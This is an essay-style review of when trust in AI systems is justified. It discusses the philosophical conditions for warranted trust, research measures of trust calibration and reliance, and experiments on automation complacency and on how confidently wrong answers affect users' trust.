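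Gradual change is especially hard to notice. Suppose a doctor sees ten outputs a day from a system whose accuracy slips from 98% to 95%. She used to get an error about every five days and now gets one about every two. Even if she recognised every error, it could take her weeks to be sure that anything had changed, and someone who trusts the system will dismiss the first few as bad luck. Vigilance is compatible with trust, but one person may not be able to maintain enough of both. *Attitudinal Tensions* suggests that one solution could be for some people to trust the system while others deliberate.

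### Who has to be able to ask?

Most of us trust bridges without asking about them. A driver crosses a bridge every morning without knowing what holds it up, and it would be absurd to call her trust unjustified because she couldn't question an engineer. This isn't a counterexample to the argument, because the fifth step doesn't say that the driver herself must be able to reopen the question. Inspectors look for cracks, anyone can report one, and the authorities can close the bridge. If she learned that nobody had inspected it for thirty years, or that the last inspector had lost his job for finding a crack, she would have reason to think again, even though the bridge had never fallen down.

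von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, recommends something similar for AI. He concludes that the focus should be on making the social and technical setting around a system worthy of trust, rather than just the system. Adding people around it doesn't automatically help, though. As Nguyen points out, my doctor relies on researchers, who rely on statisticians and instrument makers, and usually nobody knows how far the reliance extends. If everyone in such a chain assumes that somebody else is checking, the question may never come up. The driver doesn't need to know who inspects the bridge, but somebody does have to inspect it.

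Trust in things that nobody inspects is a harder case for the argument. People walk across fields without a survey of the ground, and they seem right to do so. The condition is admittedly weak where change is rare or immediately obvious. Solid ground seldom gives way without warning, and a walker can feel a soft patch under her feet. The condition matters more for an AI system that its developers update every few weeks and whose errors look much like its correct answers.

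If someone else can ask on the user's behalf, perhaps a machine could too. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI trust & transparency* describes an approach in which researchers would explore ways for an AI to detect that its environment has changed beyond its "reliability zone", so that it could give an alert and shift to a fallback mode. That would satisfy much of the fifth step. Boredom and fear of losing a job can affect a person's monitoring but not a machine's, and for changes that engineers can specify in advance, the machine may well do better.

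But a monitor's track record also comes from past conditions. It can count alarms without help, but after a concept shift someone has to give it new correct answers. It also checks only what its designers thought to include. A company that trusts its monitor completely therefore has the same problem with the monitor that it had with the system. It is probably best to automate the checks that machines do well and leave people free to question both the monitor and the system.

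### Is this just reliability again?

A critic could accept all of this and say that it adds nothing to reliability. People and machine together form one larger system, which deserves trust if it is right often enough. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general already take a similar, implicitly reliabilist view of machine learning. On this view, it would be enough to measure how often a hospital, including its software and its nurses, reaches the right answer.

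The critic is right that people's ability to question a system matters largely because it makes the people and the system together more reliable. But their combined record has the same limits as the machine's. Two hospitals could have used the same system for five years on similar patients, with the same overall error rate. A nurse who reports a problem gets a prompt answer at one hospital but would get a reprimand at the other, where nothing has yet happened that she needed to report. The hospitals' records will stay alike until conditions change, and then they may differ a great deal.

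Durán, who treats reliability as a propensity, could say that the first hospital was more reliable all along. That seems correct, so the argument is compatible with his kind of reliabilism. When the record doesn't show which hospital is more reliable, the argument suggests examining how each one treats a nurse who has doubts.

The record may also depend on the questioning. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers' honesty, and so the reliability of what they say, is largely an effect of their hearers' vigilance. He is writing about human communication, but firms that supply AI systems may respond to their customers in a similar way. If a firm maintains its product partly because customers would complain, its good record is weak evidence of how well the product would work once they couldn't, because the record was built under different conditions.

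The reliability of the whole doesn't cover every reason for distrust. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses a certified scoring system to predict its customers' illnesses and then raises their premiums. The company gains if the system overestimates risks. Even if it doesn't, a customer may be justified in distrusting it because she can't see how it reached her score, or because she thinks no machine should make such a decision. The insurer and its software may together be very reliable at what the insurer wants done, but that doesn't settle whether she should accept this use of her score at all.

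### When people's questions do harm

Questioning often doesn't help, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. There is experimental evidence that human overrides can make results worse. Distrust has a similar drawback. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it makes people more alert to disinformation but also more likely to disbelieve what is true. She recommends pausing before accepting or rejecting a claim, with accuracy as the goal. But she adds that this helps only people who already know something about the subject, and many people consult an AI system because they don't.

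One reply is that a doctor can question an output without overruling it. If she asks for a second reading and finds that the system was right, she has lost some time but not harmed her patient. Another reply draws on Nguyen's example of Esi, who questions memory in general but not her memory of what she had for breakfast. A hospital could similarly forbid staff to override single outputs but encourage them to report any pattern that worries them. This would prevent clumsy corrections to individual decisions, and the hospital could still find out that the system needed replacing. But it would hurt the occasional patient for whom the system was plainly wrong, because the doctor would have to follow it anyway.

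For some systems, people may be unable to usefully question either the outputs or the system as a whole. The argument would then have the uncomfortable consequence that people might do best to follow a system they are not justified in trusting. Similarly, someone with only one lifeboat available should get in, though she might still watch for signs that it is sinking.

### The case for healthy distrust

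Paaßen and colleagues go further than saying that people should be able to doubt. They think distrust itself can be desirable, and that AI research has treated trust as the only attitude worth encouraging. By *healthy distrust* they mean a justified, careful stance towards certain ways of using AI. They chose the phrase partly for effect, since "distrust" has a bad name. They argue that even if a system meets a list of technical requirements, the people it affects may not have enough reason to trust it, as the example of the insurer's customers shows.

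On their view, a person can trust and distrust the same system at once. Nguyen defines distrust as an actively questioning attitude, so on his account nobody could fully trust and distrust a system to do the same thing at the same time. The two views mostly stop conflicting once the task is specified. Nguyen observes that trusting a doctor usually means trusting her with medicine, not with modal logic or jazz. Similarly, someone can trust a language model to correct her spelling and distrust it to summarise a contract. She then has to know where one task ends and the next begins, which is not always easy with a system that people use for almost anything.

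There is some evidence that distrust helps in unfamiliar circumstances. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments by Schul and others in which people in a distrustful state did better than trusting people in unusual environments, where routine strategies are less helpful. This fits the worry that people who have stopped checking are slow to notice a change. But the studies come from general psychology, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who has used the same AI system every day for a year.

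Paaßen and colleagues also distinguish people who decide to use a system from people who only live with the results. They borrow from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who defines *risk* as possible harm from one's own decisions and *danger* as possible harm from outside. A bank that adopts a scoring system takes a risk, whereas the people it scores face a danger. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so in his view it makes no sense to expect those people to trust the system, although they can still criticise the institution that uses it. On Nguyen's account, they could trust it by no longer questioning it. But their trust would be justified only if somebody could act on a doubt, and they usually can't do that themselves.

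### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

Trusting a system may not require that anybody can explain how it works, even if being able to question it does. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) grants that some kinds of trust may require explanations, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI, and that the appropriate kinds don't need explanations. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a Philosopher's Zone interview, he says that good evidence of a system working well over time is enough to justify an unquestioning attitude towards it. He imagines finding an alien device in a field that is excellent at suggesting recipes he likes. Nobody can explain it even in principle, but after enough use it seems fine to rely on it.

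Baron claims, as Robertson (2025) puts it in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis". Ning Fan disagrees, arguing that the opacity of such systems makes it inappropriate to trust them. Robertson replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. On Baron's view, whether trust is appropriate depends largely on whether the inductive basis is still sound.

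Baron's device is a favourable case because he tests it every evening by cooking the recipe and tasting it. If the device began to fail, or his tastes changed, he would know by the end of dinner and could throw it away. A doctor who follows a diagnostic system may not learn for months whether it was right, and may never learn whether it was right about the patients who were sent home. Baron replies to this kind of worry that researchers can measure a system's accuracy under changed circumstances, for example in Australia as well as America, without looking inside it. But this works only for changes the researchers have thought of, and only if someone keeps measuring.

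The argument requires only a good chance of finding out in time if conditions have changed, not a full explanation. Requiring proof that they had not changed would rule out trusting almost anything. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that conclusions are uncertain even in entirely human science, because inductive reasoning always carries a risk of error. Other scientists can still repeat an experiment without knowing what went on in the first scientist's head, and a hospital can compare a system's diagnoses with later biopsies without understanding its calculations.

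An explanation can still help someone who wants to object. In the interview, Baron considers a person whom the government has told to repay a large welfare debt because an AI system calculated that she owed it. He says a useful explanation would enable her to challenge the decision if she needed to. But she might also manage with less, such as the payment records the system used and an official with the authority to correct them. A complete account of how the system works would not help her much if no official would listen.

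## How do researchers measure whether trust fits a system?

To learn whether its staff would stop trusting a system that had begun to fail, a hospital can measure how closely their trust follows what the system can do. Human-factors researchers call this match *calibration*. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, credit the idea to Bonnie Muir's 1987 work and to later experiments by Lee and Neville Moray. In their terms, a person *overtrusts* a system if her trust exceeds its capabilities, and *distrusts* it if her trust falls short of them. This sense of distrust is weaker than Nguyen's, because it doesn't require the person to question anything.

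Both mistakes can cause harm. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and the neglect or underuse of it *disuse*. These are behaviors that tend to result from the attitudes of overtrust and distrust, respectively.

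False alarms commonly cause disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity didn't consider how rare the fault was. Suppose 10 readings in every 1,000 come from a faulty machine, and an alarm goes off for 90% of the faulty readings and 10% of the others. It will go off 9 times for real faults and 99 times for readings from working machines, so only one alarm in twelve is real. An operator who expects most alarms to be false is well calibrated, but she should still respond to every alarm if a missed fault would do more harm than eleven needless checks.

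Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for how it will affect people's performance. The operator does whatever work the machine doesn't, and may misuse or disuse the machine as a result, so poor calibration isn't always the user's fault.

### Resolution and specificity

A person's trust can be accurate on average but barely distinguish more capable systems from less capable ones. Suppose three systems are right 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, and a user expects them to be right 70%, 75% and 80% of the time. Her average expectation is correct, but her expectations span only 10 percentage points, while the systems' accuracy spans 50. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, where resolution is how precisely a person's trust differentiates levels of capability.

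*Specificity* is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part or aspect of a system. With high *functional* specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to how well it works. A doctor might trust a program to measure a tumour but not to classify it as benign or malignant. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole program. With high *temporal* specificity, her trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, including those caused by the situation rather than the machine. With low temporal specificity, it follows only long-term changes in capability.

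Temporal specificity matters most when conditions change, because a person can then become badly calibrated even if her trust stays the same. In the earlier example, a system's accuracy fell from 94% to 79% when it began to receive more unusual cases. A user who expected 94% would have been well calibrated one month and overtrusting the next. Good resolution between systems wouldn't have helped her. Functional specificity would have helped if she knew which cases were unusual, but not if accuracy had fallen because the right answers to the usual cases had changed.

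More temporal specificity isn't always better, though. A system that is right 90% of the time will, by chance, make two or more mistakes in about a quarter of all batches of ten. A user who trusted it less after each of those batches would be reacting to random variation. On Nguyen's account, trust partly consists in deflecting such small doubts, so trusting anything seems to require giving up some temporal specificity.

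### Asking people how much they trust

Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. To place someone on this graph, a researcher has to put trust and capability on the same scale, which is hard. For example, it isn't clear what trust score out of seven is right for a system that is correct 90% of the time.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signs. Because trust is an attitude, self-reports are the obvious place to start. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 publications in which researchers tried to calibrate people's trust. Sixteen studies used the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and colleagues, a questionnaire in which people rate how much they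 agree with statements about a system. Others used only a single question.

Questionnaires are cheap but have several weaknesses. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many mix up different definitions of trust by asking about both a person's attitude and what she intends to do. People may also misremember how they felt, and a pilot can't stop to fill in a form during a landing. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust requires risk. In their view, a researcher isn't measuring trust if she asks people whether they trust a model to do a trivial task and they lose nothing when it fails.

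Even if the trust ratings are good, researchers have to compare them with the system's capability. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most commonly give one group a reliable system and another group an unreliable one, and call trust calibrated if the first group reports more of it. This shows only that people can tell the systems apart, and they might still trust the unreliable one far too much.

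Some researchers instead correlate trust with reliability across several levels, which has much the same problem. If someone expects 80%, 90% and 100% accuracy from systems that achieve 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is perfect even though she overestimates every system by 20 points. Asking people how often they think a system is right avoids the problem of scales, but people don't necessarily act on their estimates. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites an experiment by Wiegmann and others in which participants' estimates of an aid's reliability didn't match how they used it.

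The people in these studies also differ from the ones whose trust matters most. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 publications, and only a few in which the participants were experts at the task. Only two publications concerned medicine. Many other medical papers didn't qualify because the researchers had tried to raise people's trust without regard to how good the system was, so they couldn't tell whether more trust was an improvement.

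### Watching what people do

Because of these problems, many researchers prefer to observe behaviour. The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. It can be high even when users don't rely on the system. Suppose a user and a system each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They'll agree on 58% of the questions even if the user never looks at the advice, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%.

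The *switching rate* avoids this. The user answers first, then sees the advice, and the researcher counts how often she changes her answer when the system disagrees. If the answers are numbers, the researcher can also measure how far she moves toward the advice. Someone who guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway. But people who answer first may treat the advice differently from people who see it straight away, so the switching rate may not reflect how people behave at work.

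Neither rate shows whether the user was right to follow the advice. Researchers therefore also count *over-reliance*, which is following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting it when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that these definitions lead to contradictions. People working with an AI system often do better than they would alone but worse than the system would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from following bad advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

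Most of a user's mistakes can count as over-reliance even when she would make fewer by following the system more often. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a user working alone is right 70% of the time. She follows the system on 90 of 100 cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. She makes 9 mistakes by following it and 3 by using her own judgement on the other 10 cases. Three quarters of her mistakes are over-reliance by the usual definition, but she would have made 10 mistakes instead of 12 if she had followed the system every time.

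The usual definitions are flawed because they judge each decision by its outcome. If a doctor has good reason to think that a system is more likely to be right than she is, she is right to follow it, even if it turns out to be wrong. The definitions also count every mistake equally, whether the system's advice was about as likely to be right as the person's own answer or plainly worse.

Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to trust. Lee and See's framework allows for operators who trust an automated system but don't have time to switch it on. Other people may follow a system they doubt because they're tired or want less work. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and reliance generally go together, but the strength of the relationship varies widely. If a hospital requires nurses to respond to every alert, a researcher could observe complete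 reliance without learning anything about the nurses' trust.

Physiological measures, such as eye-tracking and recordings of brain activity, might reveal attitudes that behaviour hides. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that lower skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal and mental effort, goes with higher trust in automation. But a bored operator might also have low skin conductance. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) adds that physiological measures usually need special hardware. Eye-tracking may be the most useful measure here because it can show how often people check a system, and so whether they could notice a change.

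### Why matching the average can gain nothing

A person can follow a system as often as it is right and still not rely on it appropriately. Suppose a system is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so its average accuracy is 70%. The user is right 70% of the time on both kinds when she works alone. Within each kind, whether she follows a piece of advice is unrelated to whether it is right.

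| Advice the user follows | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% of all advice | 84% | 56% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% of easy, 50% of hard | 88% | 60% | 74% |
| All easy, no hard | 90% | 70% | 80% |

If *e* is the share of easy advice she follows and *h* the share of hard advice, her overall accuracy is

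0.70 + 0.10 × (e − h)

If a user follows easy and hard advice equally often, the rate doesn't affect how well she does. If she follows 70% of each because the system is 70% accurate, she looks well calibrated but does no better than she would without the system.

She does better if she follows each kind of advice as often as it is right, but this still isn't the best she can do. On easy cases, where the advice is right 90% of the time, she rejects 10% of it. She can't tell which advice is wrong, so most of what she rejects is right. She should always follow the system on the kinds of cases where it is better than she is, and ignore it where it is worse.

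This rule also holds up better if the mix of cases changes. Suppose hard cases become 80% of the total. The user who follows all advice on easy cases and none on hard cases falls to 74% accuracy, which is still better than she would do alone. The user who follows 90% of the advice on easy cases and 50% on hard cases falls to about 66%, so she would do better without the system. Knowing where a system is good protects a user against this kind of shift, as long as she can tell easy cases from hard ones. It doesn't protect her if the system's accuracy on one kind of case changes. If the system's accuracy on easy cases dropped to 50% while the mix stayed even, the user with the best rule would fall from 80% to 60%, and would need temporal specificity to recover.

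Jacovi and Miller consider a model that performs no better than chance overall. If an explanation shows that the model is more likely to be right on certain types of cases, people can trust its answers on those cases more, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. In their view, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

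### A benchmark from decision theory

Guo and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a user loses by relying on a system too much or too little, and how much she loses by relying on it in the wrong cases. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's answer and the system's advice, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The ideal decision-maker can still be wrong, because she knows only how likely each answer is to be right given what she sees.

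The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the user sides with the system. It excludes cases where the two agree, because nobody can tell whose answer the user is following there. *R* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, *B* is the user's actual score, and *R*₀ is the baseline, the better of the scores from always following the system and never following it. The most anyone can gain over the baseline by combining the user's judgment with the system's is then Δ = *R* − *R*₀.

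They also calculate Rᵐ, the best score possible for someone who sides with the system exactly as often as the user does but chooses the best occasions. This splits the user's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Suppose the user in the example who follows 90% of easy advice and 50% of hard advice faces 100 easy and 100 hard yes-or-no questions, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They disagree on 34 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The ideal decision-maker sides with the system on all 34 easy disagreements and none of the hard ones, so the appropriate reliance level is 34 out of 84, or about 40%, which is far from the system's average accuracy.

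The user sides with the system on about 56 of the 84 disagreements, or 66%. The best she could do at that rate is to side with it on all 34 easy disagreements and about 22 hard ones, which would give her a score of 75.7%. Her actual score is 74%. The baseline is 70% and the ideal is 80%, so the possible gain is 10 points. Her reliance loss is the gap between 80% and 75.7%, or 43% of the possible gain, and her discrimination loss is the gap between 75.7% and 74%, or 17%. A user who sided with the system on a random 40% of disagreements would have the appropriate reliance level and so no reliance loss, but she would score 70%, and her discrimination loss would be the whole possible gain.

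Separating how often people follow a system from whether they follow it on the right questions changes how researchers interpret experiments. In a study by Bansal and others, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI system's help. The researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the system too often, but that this did very little harm to their results. Following it on the wrong questions did much more harm, so telling people to trust the system less would have helped little. In another study, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained hardly anything from their answers, so researchers could learn little from the experiment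 about how well people and AI can complement each other.

The method requires the researcher to know what each person would have answered without the system. The final answer also has to be either the person's or the system's, which rules out compromises between two numbers. The method can also overstate what people could have achieved. If every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, treating the observed outcomes as the true probabilities gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate.

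The ideal decision-maker also knows how the cases in the experiment came about. A hospital could use her score to judge its doctors' reliance last year, but the right level of reliance may have changed if conditions have changed since then. The method measures how well people used a system under known conditions. Researchers have to change those conditions to find out whether people would respond.

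### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

Trust can match a system's capabilities just by luck. Jacovi and Miller illustrate this with an AI model that has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both. Someone who trusts the model because of its interface may well be right, but she'd trust it just as much if the model were bad. They call her trust *unwarranted*, because trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

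Some researchers define trustworthiness relative to a "contract", an explicit or implicit agreement about what the system will do. A system can meet one contract but not another. For example, a model might diagnose patients accurately overall but do worse for one group than for another, which would make it trustworthy for overall accuracy but not for fairness.

A researcher could test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and then measuring their trust again. She could make the system worse, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes as a result, the more of it was warranted. Of the measures in this section, this one bears most directly on whether people would notice if a system began to fail.

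Changing a system's accuracy to see whether trust follows has the same weakness as correlations, since trust can move in the right direction but too far or not far enough. The result also depends on how large the change is and how long the researcher waits. People notice large falls in accuracy sooner than small ones, so the same person's trust could look warranted in one experiment and unwarranted in another. And a hospital can't secretly degrade a system that it is using on patients, although it could do so in a simulation.

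Testing one user alone can mislead when her trust rests on other people. If someone secretly weakened a bridge overnight, a driver would cross it the next morning as confidently as before. But if inspectors found the damage within a month and closed the bridge, her trust would change then. Jacovi and Miller allow for this, since they count expert opinion as one way non-experts can come to have warranted trust. Testing the whole organisation would often make more sense. A hospital could plant a fault in a practice version of its system and record how long it takes for one person to report the fault and another to act on the report.

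### Is calibration the right goal?

John Lee did much to make calibration a central idea, but he and Erin Chiou have since argued that research on it neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, as well as outcomes for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. They want designers to support a process of *trusting* instead, through automation that responds to people. They also want researchers to study how people can influence automation as well as how it influences them. They argue that when people work alongside automation instead of supervising it, its ability to respond and to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability.

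Suppose a program that assigns hospital beds keeps sending frail patients to a ward too far from the lifts. If calibration is the goal, the nurses should learn not to trust the program with frail patients and reassign those patients themselves. If the program is responsive, the nurses can tell it about the lifts and it will plan differently, so their doubts also improve the system. But a program would also be responsive if it changed its plan whenever a nurse objected, even when the plan was right. Someone still has to compare the revised plans with the original ones to find out whether the changes help, so responsiveness seems to add to calibration more than it replaces it.

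Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration assumes a fixed and well-defined decision. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. She takes it, but the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well calibrated for the length of the path, but that is little evidence that she made a good decision, since she might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

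Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction between *small-world* problems, where people can list the possible states and consequences, and *large-world* problems, where they can't. In a small world, researchers can identify the correct answers and compare people's trust with how often the system gives them. In a large world, there may be no correct answer. People's goals may also change while they use the system, sometimes because of it, which changes the standard for judging the system. Following advice is then only one way to handle uncertainty, and people can also adopt a rule or proceed in small steps. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people choose between such strategies and work out what they are trying to achieve. They accept that calibration is useful for small-world problems but object that researchers apply it far beyond them.

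A decision theorist might reply that the hiker's problem just needs a better description. If the hiker cares about getting home safely, the researcher should score the paths by safety rather than length, and could then say that she relied too much on a tool that measured the wrong thing. Benk and Sokol consider this kind of reply, using the framework of Guo and colleagues as an example, and answer that it works only because someone has already settled what the decision is. They also discuss work by Hullman and others, who found that studies of AI-assisted decisions often leave the decision problem underspecified. According to Benk and Sokol, Hullman and her colleagues conclude that studies without a utility-theoretic framework can't support sufficiently rigorous claims about how people ought to decide, and should count as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol think this standard would exclude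 the situations that matter most.

The decision theorists seem right that saying someone relied "too much" is a claim about what she should have done, so it needs a standard for a good result and some account of what she could have known. Without these, a researcher can still describe what the hiker did and whether she considered other options, but has no grounds for a score. Benk and Sokol also seem right that researchers can get a score too easily by replacing the real problem with a simpler one. For example, rescoring the paths by safety helps only if somebody has thought of shelter.

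Even a question that seems as small and definite as whether a patient has sepsis can be unsettled in this way. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so a nurse who followed the same alerts on the same patients could count as over-relying by one definition but not by the other.

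## What do people do when a system's reliability changes?

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, and so missing its failures. Aviation researchers had long worried about it in the cockpit, and NASA's scheme for classifying aircraft incidents already defined it in the 1970s. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reported what they believed was the first experiment to show its effects on people's performance.

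Researchers gave 24 adults a simulated cockpit with three tasks on one screen. Each person used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, moved fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults. People always did the first two tasks by hand, but an automatic aid did most of the third. When a gauge's pointer drifted from its normal position, the aid usually turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the aid missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also said that the aid wasn't completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed.

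Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some people the aid always caught 14 of them (87.5%), for others it always caught 9 (56.25%), and for the rest it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After 100 minutes, spread over four sessions, the researchers switched the aid off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete failure.

In the first ten minutes, people using an aid with constant reliability and people using one whose reliability alternated didn't differ significantly in how many of the aid's missed faults they caught. In every ten-minute block after that, the alternating group caught more. After forty minutes, they were catching over 80% of the missed faults, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the aid stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

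Whether the constant aid was good or bad made no significant difference to how well people found faults. People whose aid always caught 9 faults every ten minutes had 7 left to find, while people with the alternating aid had an average of 4.5. If practice at finding faults kept people alert, the first group should have done better, but it did worse.

### Why a steady aid lowers vigilance

Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, a mindset that people form when they first encounter a device and that grows stronger each time they encounter it again in the same way. On this explanation, people whose aid had constant reliability decided early what it was like and stopped questioning that judgment, while people whose aid alternated in reliability never had the chance to form a settled view. This is close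 to Nguyen's idea that people who trust something deflect small doubts about it.

The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers measured how many faults people caught, not what they thought of the aid. The design of the task may also have contributed. A fault that nobody noticed went away after ten seconds, and the green light stayed on throughout. Someone who rarely looked at the gauges would have seen few signs that she was missing anything, so even an aid that missed almost half the faults could have seemed adequate to her. People with the alternating aid could miss faults in the same way, but the number left for them to find kept changing, which may have given them a reason to check the gauges again.

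Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran a version with 40 people, and the same gap appeared after about 20 minutes. They also tested people who only had to watch the gauges, and these people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the aid's reliability varied. So a steady aid seems to lower people's vigilance only when other work competes for their attention.

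In the 1992 experiment, people with a steady aid could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing anything else worse. Those with the alternating aid did just as well with the joystick and the fuel, and they responded to faults just as quickly. Both groups had also been equally good at spotting faults by hand during practice. A sensible focus on the tasks the researchers had told them to concentrate on therefore doesn't seem to explain why people with a steady aid watched the gauges less closely.

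Complacency also does little visible harm while the aid works. Suppose one operator catches 80% of the faults her aid misses and another catches 40%. If both aids catch 14 of every 16 faults, the first operator and her aid together catch 97.5% of all faults, and the second pair catches 92.5%. A manager comparing their records would see a gap of five percentage points and might not investigate it. If the aids then fail completely, the first operator still catches 80% of the faults, while the second catches only 40%.

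In a companion experiment in the 1992 report, the researchers found that people can miss many of a system's lapses even when the automation is new to them. They automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and planted small lapses, such as letting the target drift slowly or shutting off a pump late. People later reported noticing 50% of the lapses in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. These percentages are rough because only six people supervised each task. People did no worse when they took a task back after these short periods of automation, which suggests that a short break from a task doesn't by itself harm performance.

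### Losing trust and regaining it

People lose trust in a system when they can see its faults, but this takes time. Lee and Moray studied this with a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators could run automatically or by hand. The thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* covers four experiments with the plant and reports that even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. The operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the system. An operator who doubts the automatic controller may still leave it on if she has even less confidence in her own skill.

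Researchers are less sure how trust in a new system grows. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, also used a simulated pasteurisation plant. They concluded that trust is based first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates, but their results didn't fit this sequence, and faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

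In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues compared automated aids that got worse with aids that got better. People had to identify the dominant colour in each of 300 trials, with a recommendation from an aid. In one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust started high and then declined. In a second group, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust also declined. Trust increased only in the third group, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%.

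Oddly, people can lose trust in an aid while it is improving. They may learn to ignore an aid that is wrong half the time, and then not notice when its advice becomes good. The reverse may have happened in the flight simulator, where people who weren't looking had little chance to notice how much the aid was missing. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that an aid's reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in their own ability. Perhaps confident people compared the advice with their own answers and so could better judge it.

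Some researchers conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough. Waiting would probably protect trust, but it might not keep people vigilant. In the flight simulator, the people who missed the aid's failures were those who had only used it when its reliability was constant.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) uses a betting game to show in more detail how a few bad errors can affect people long afterwards. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system. They guessed whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their guess, and then learned whether they had won. The questions were about made-up facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Normally, the system was right about 70% of the time and its confidence score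 was a good guide, falling between 45% and 85% when the answer was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong.

For one group, the researchers replaced questions 11 to 15 with five wrong answers that had scores of at least 70%. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw only normal questions. They also guessed correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%. Five right answers with low scores lowered people's bets less. After question 15, people who had seen only normal questions won about 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents for those who had seen right answers with low scores and 4.0 cents for those who had seen wrong answers with high scores.

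The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct guesses up to question 40 | Correct guesses after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
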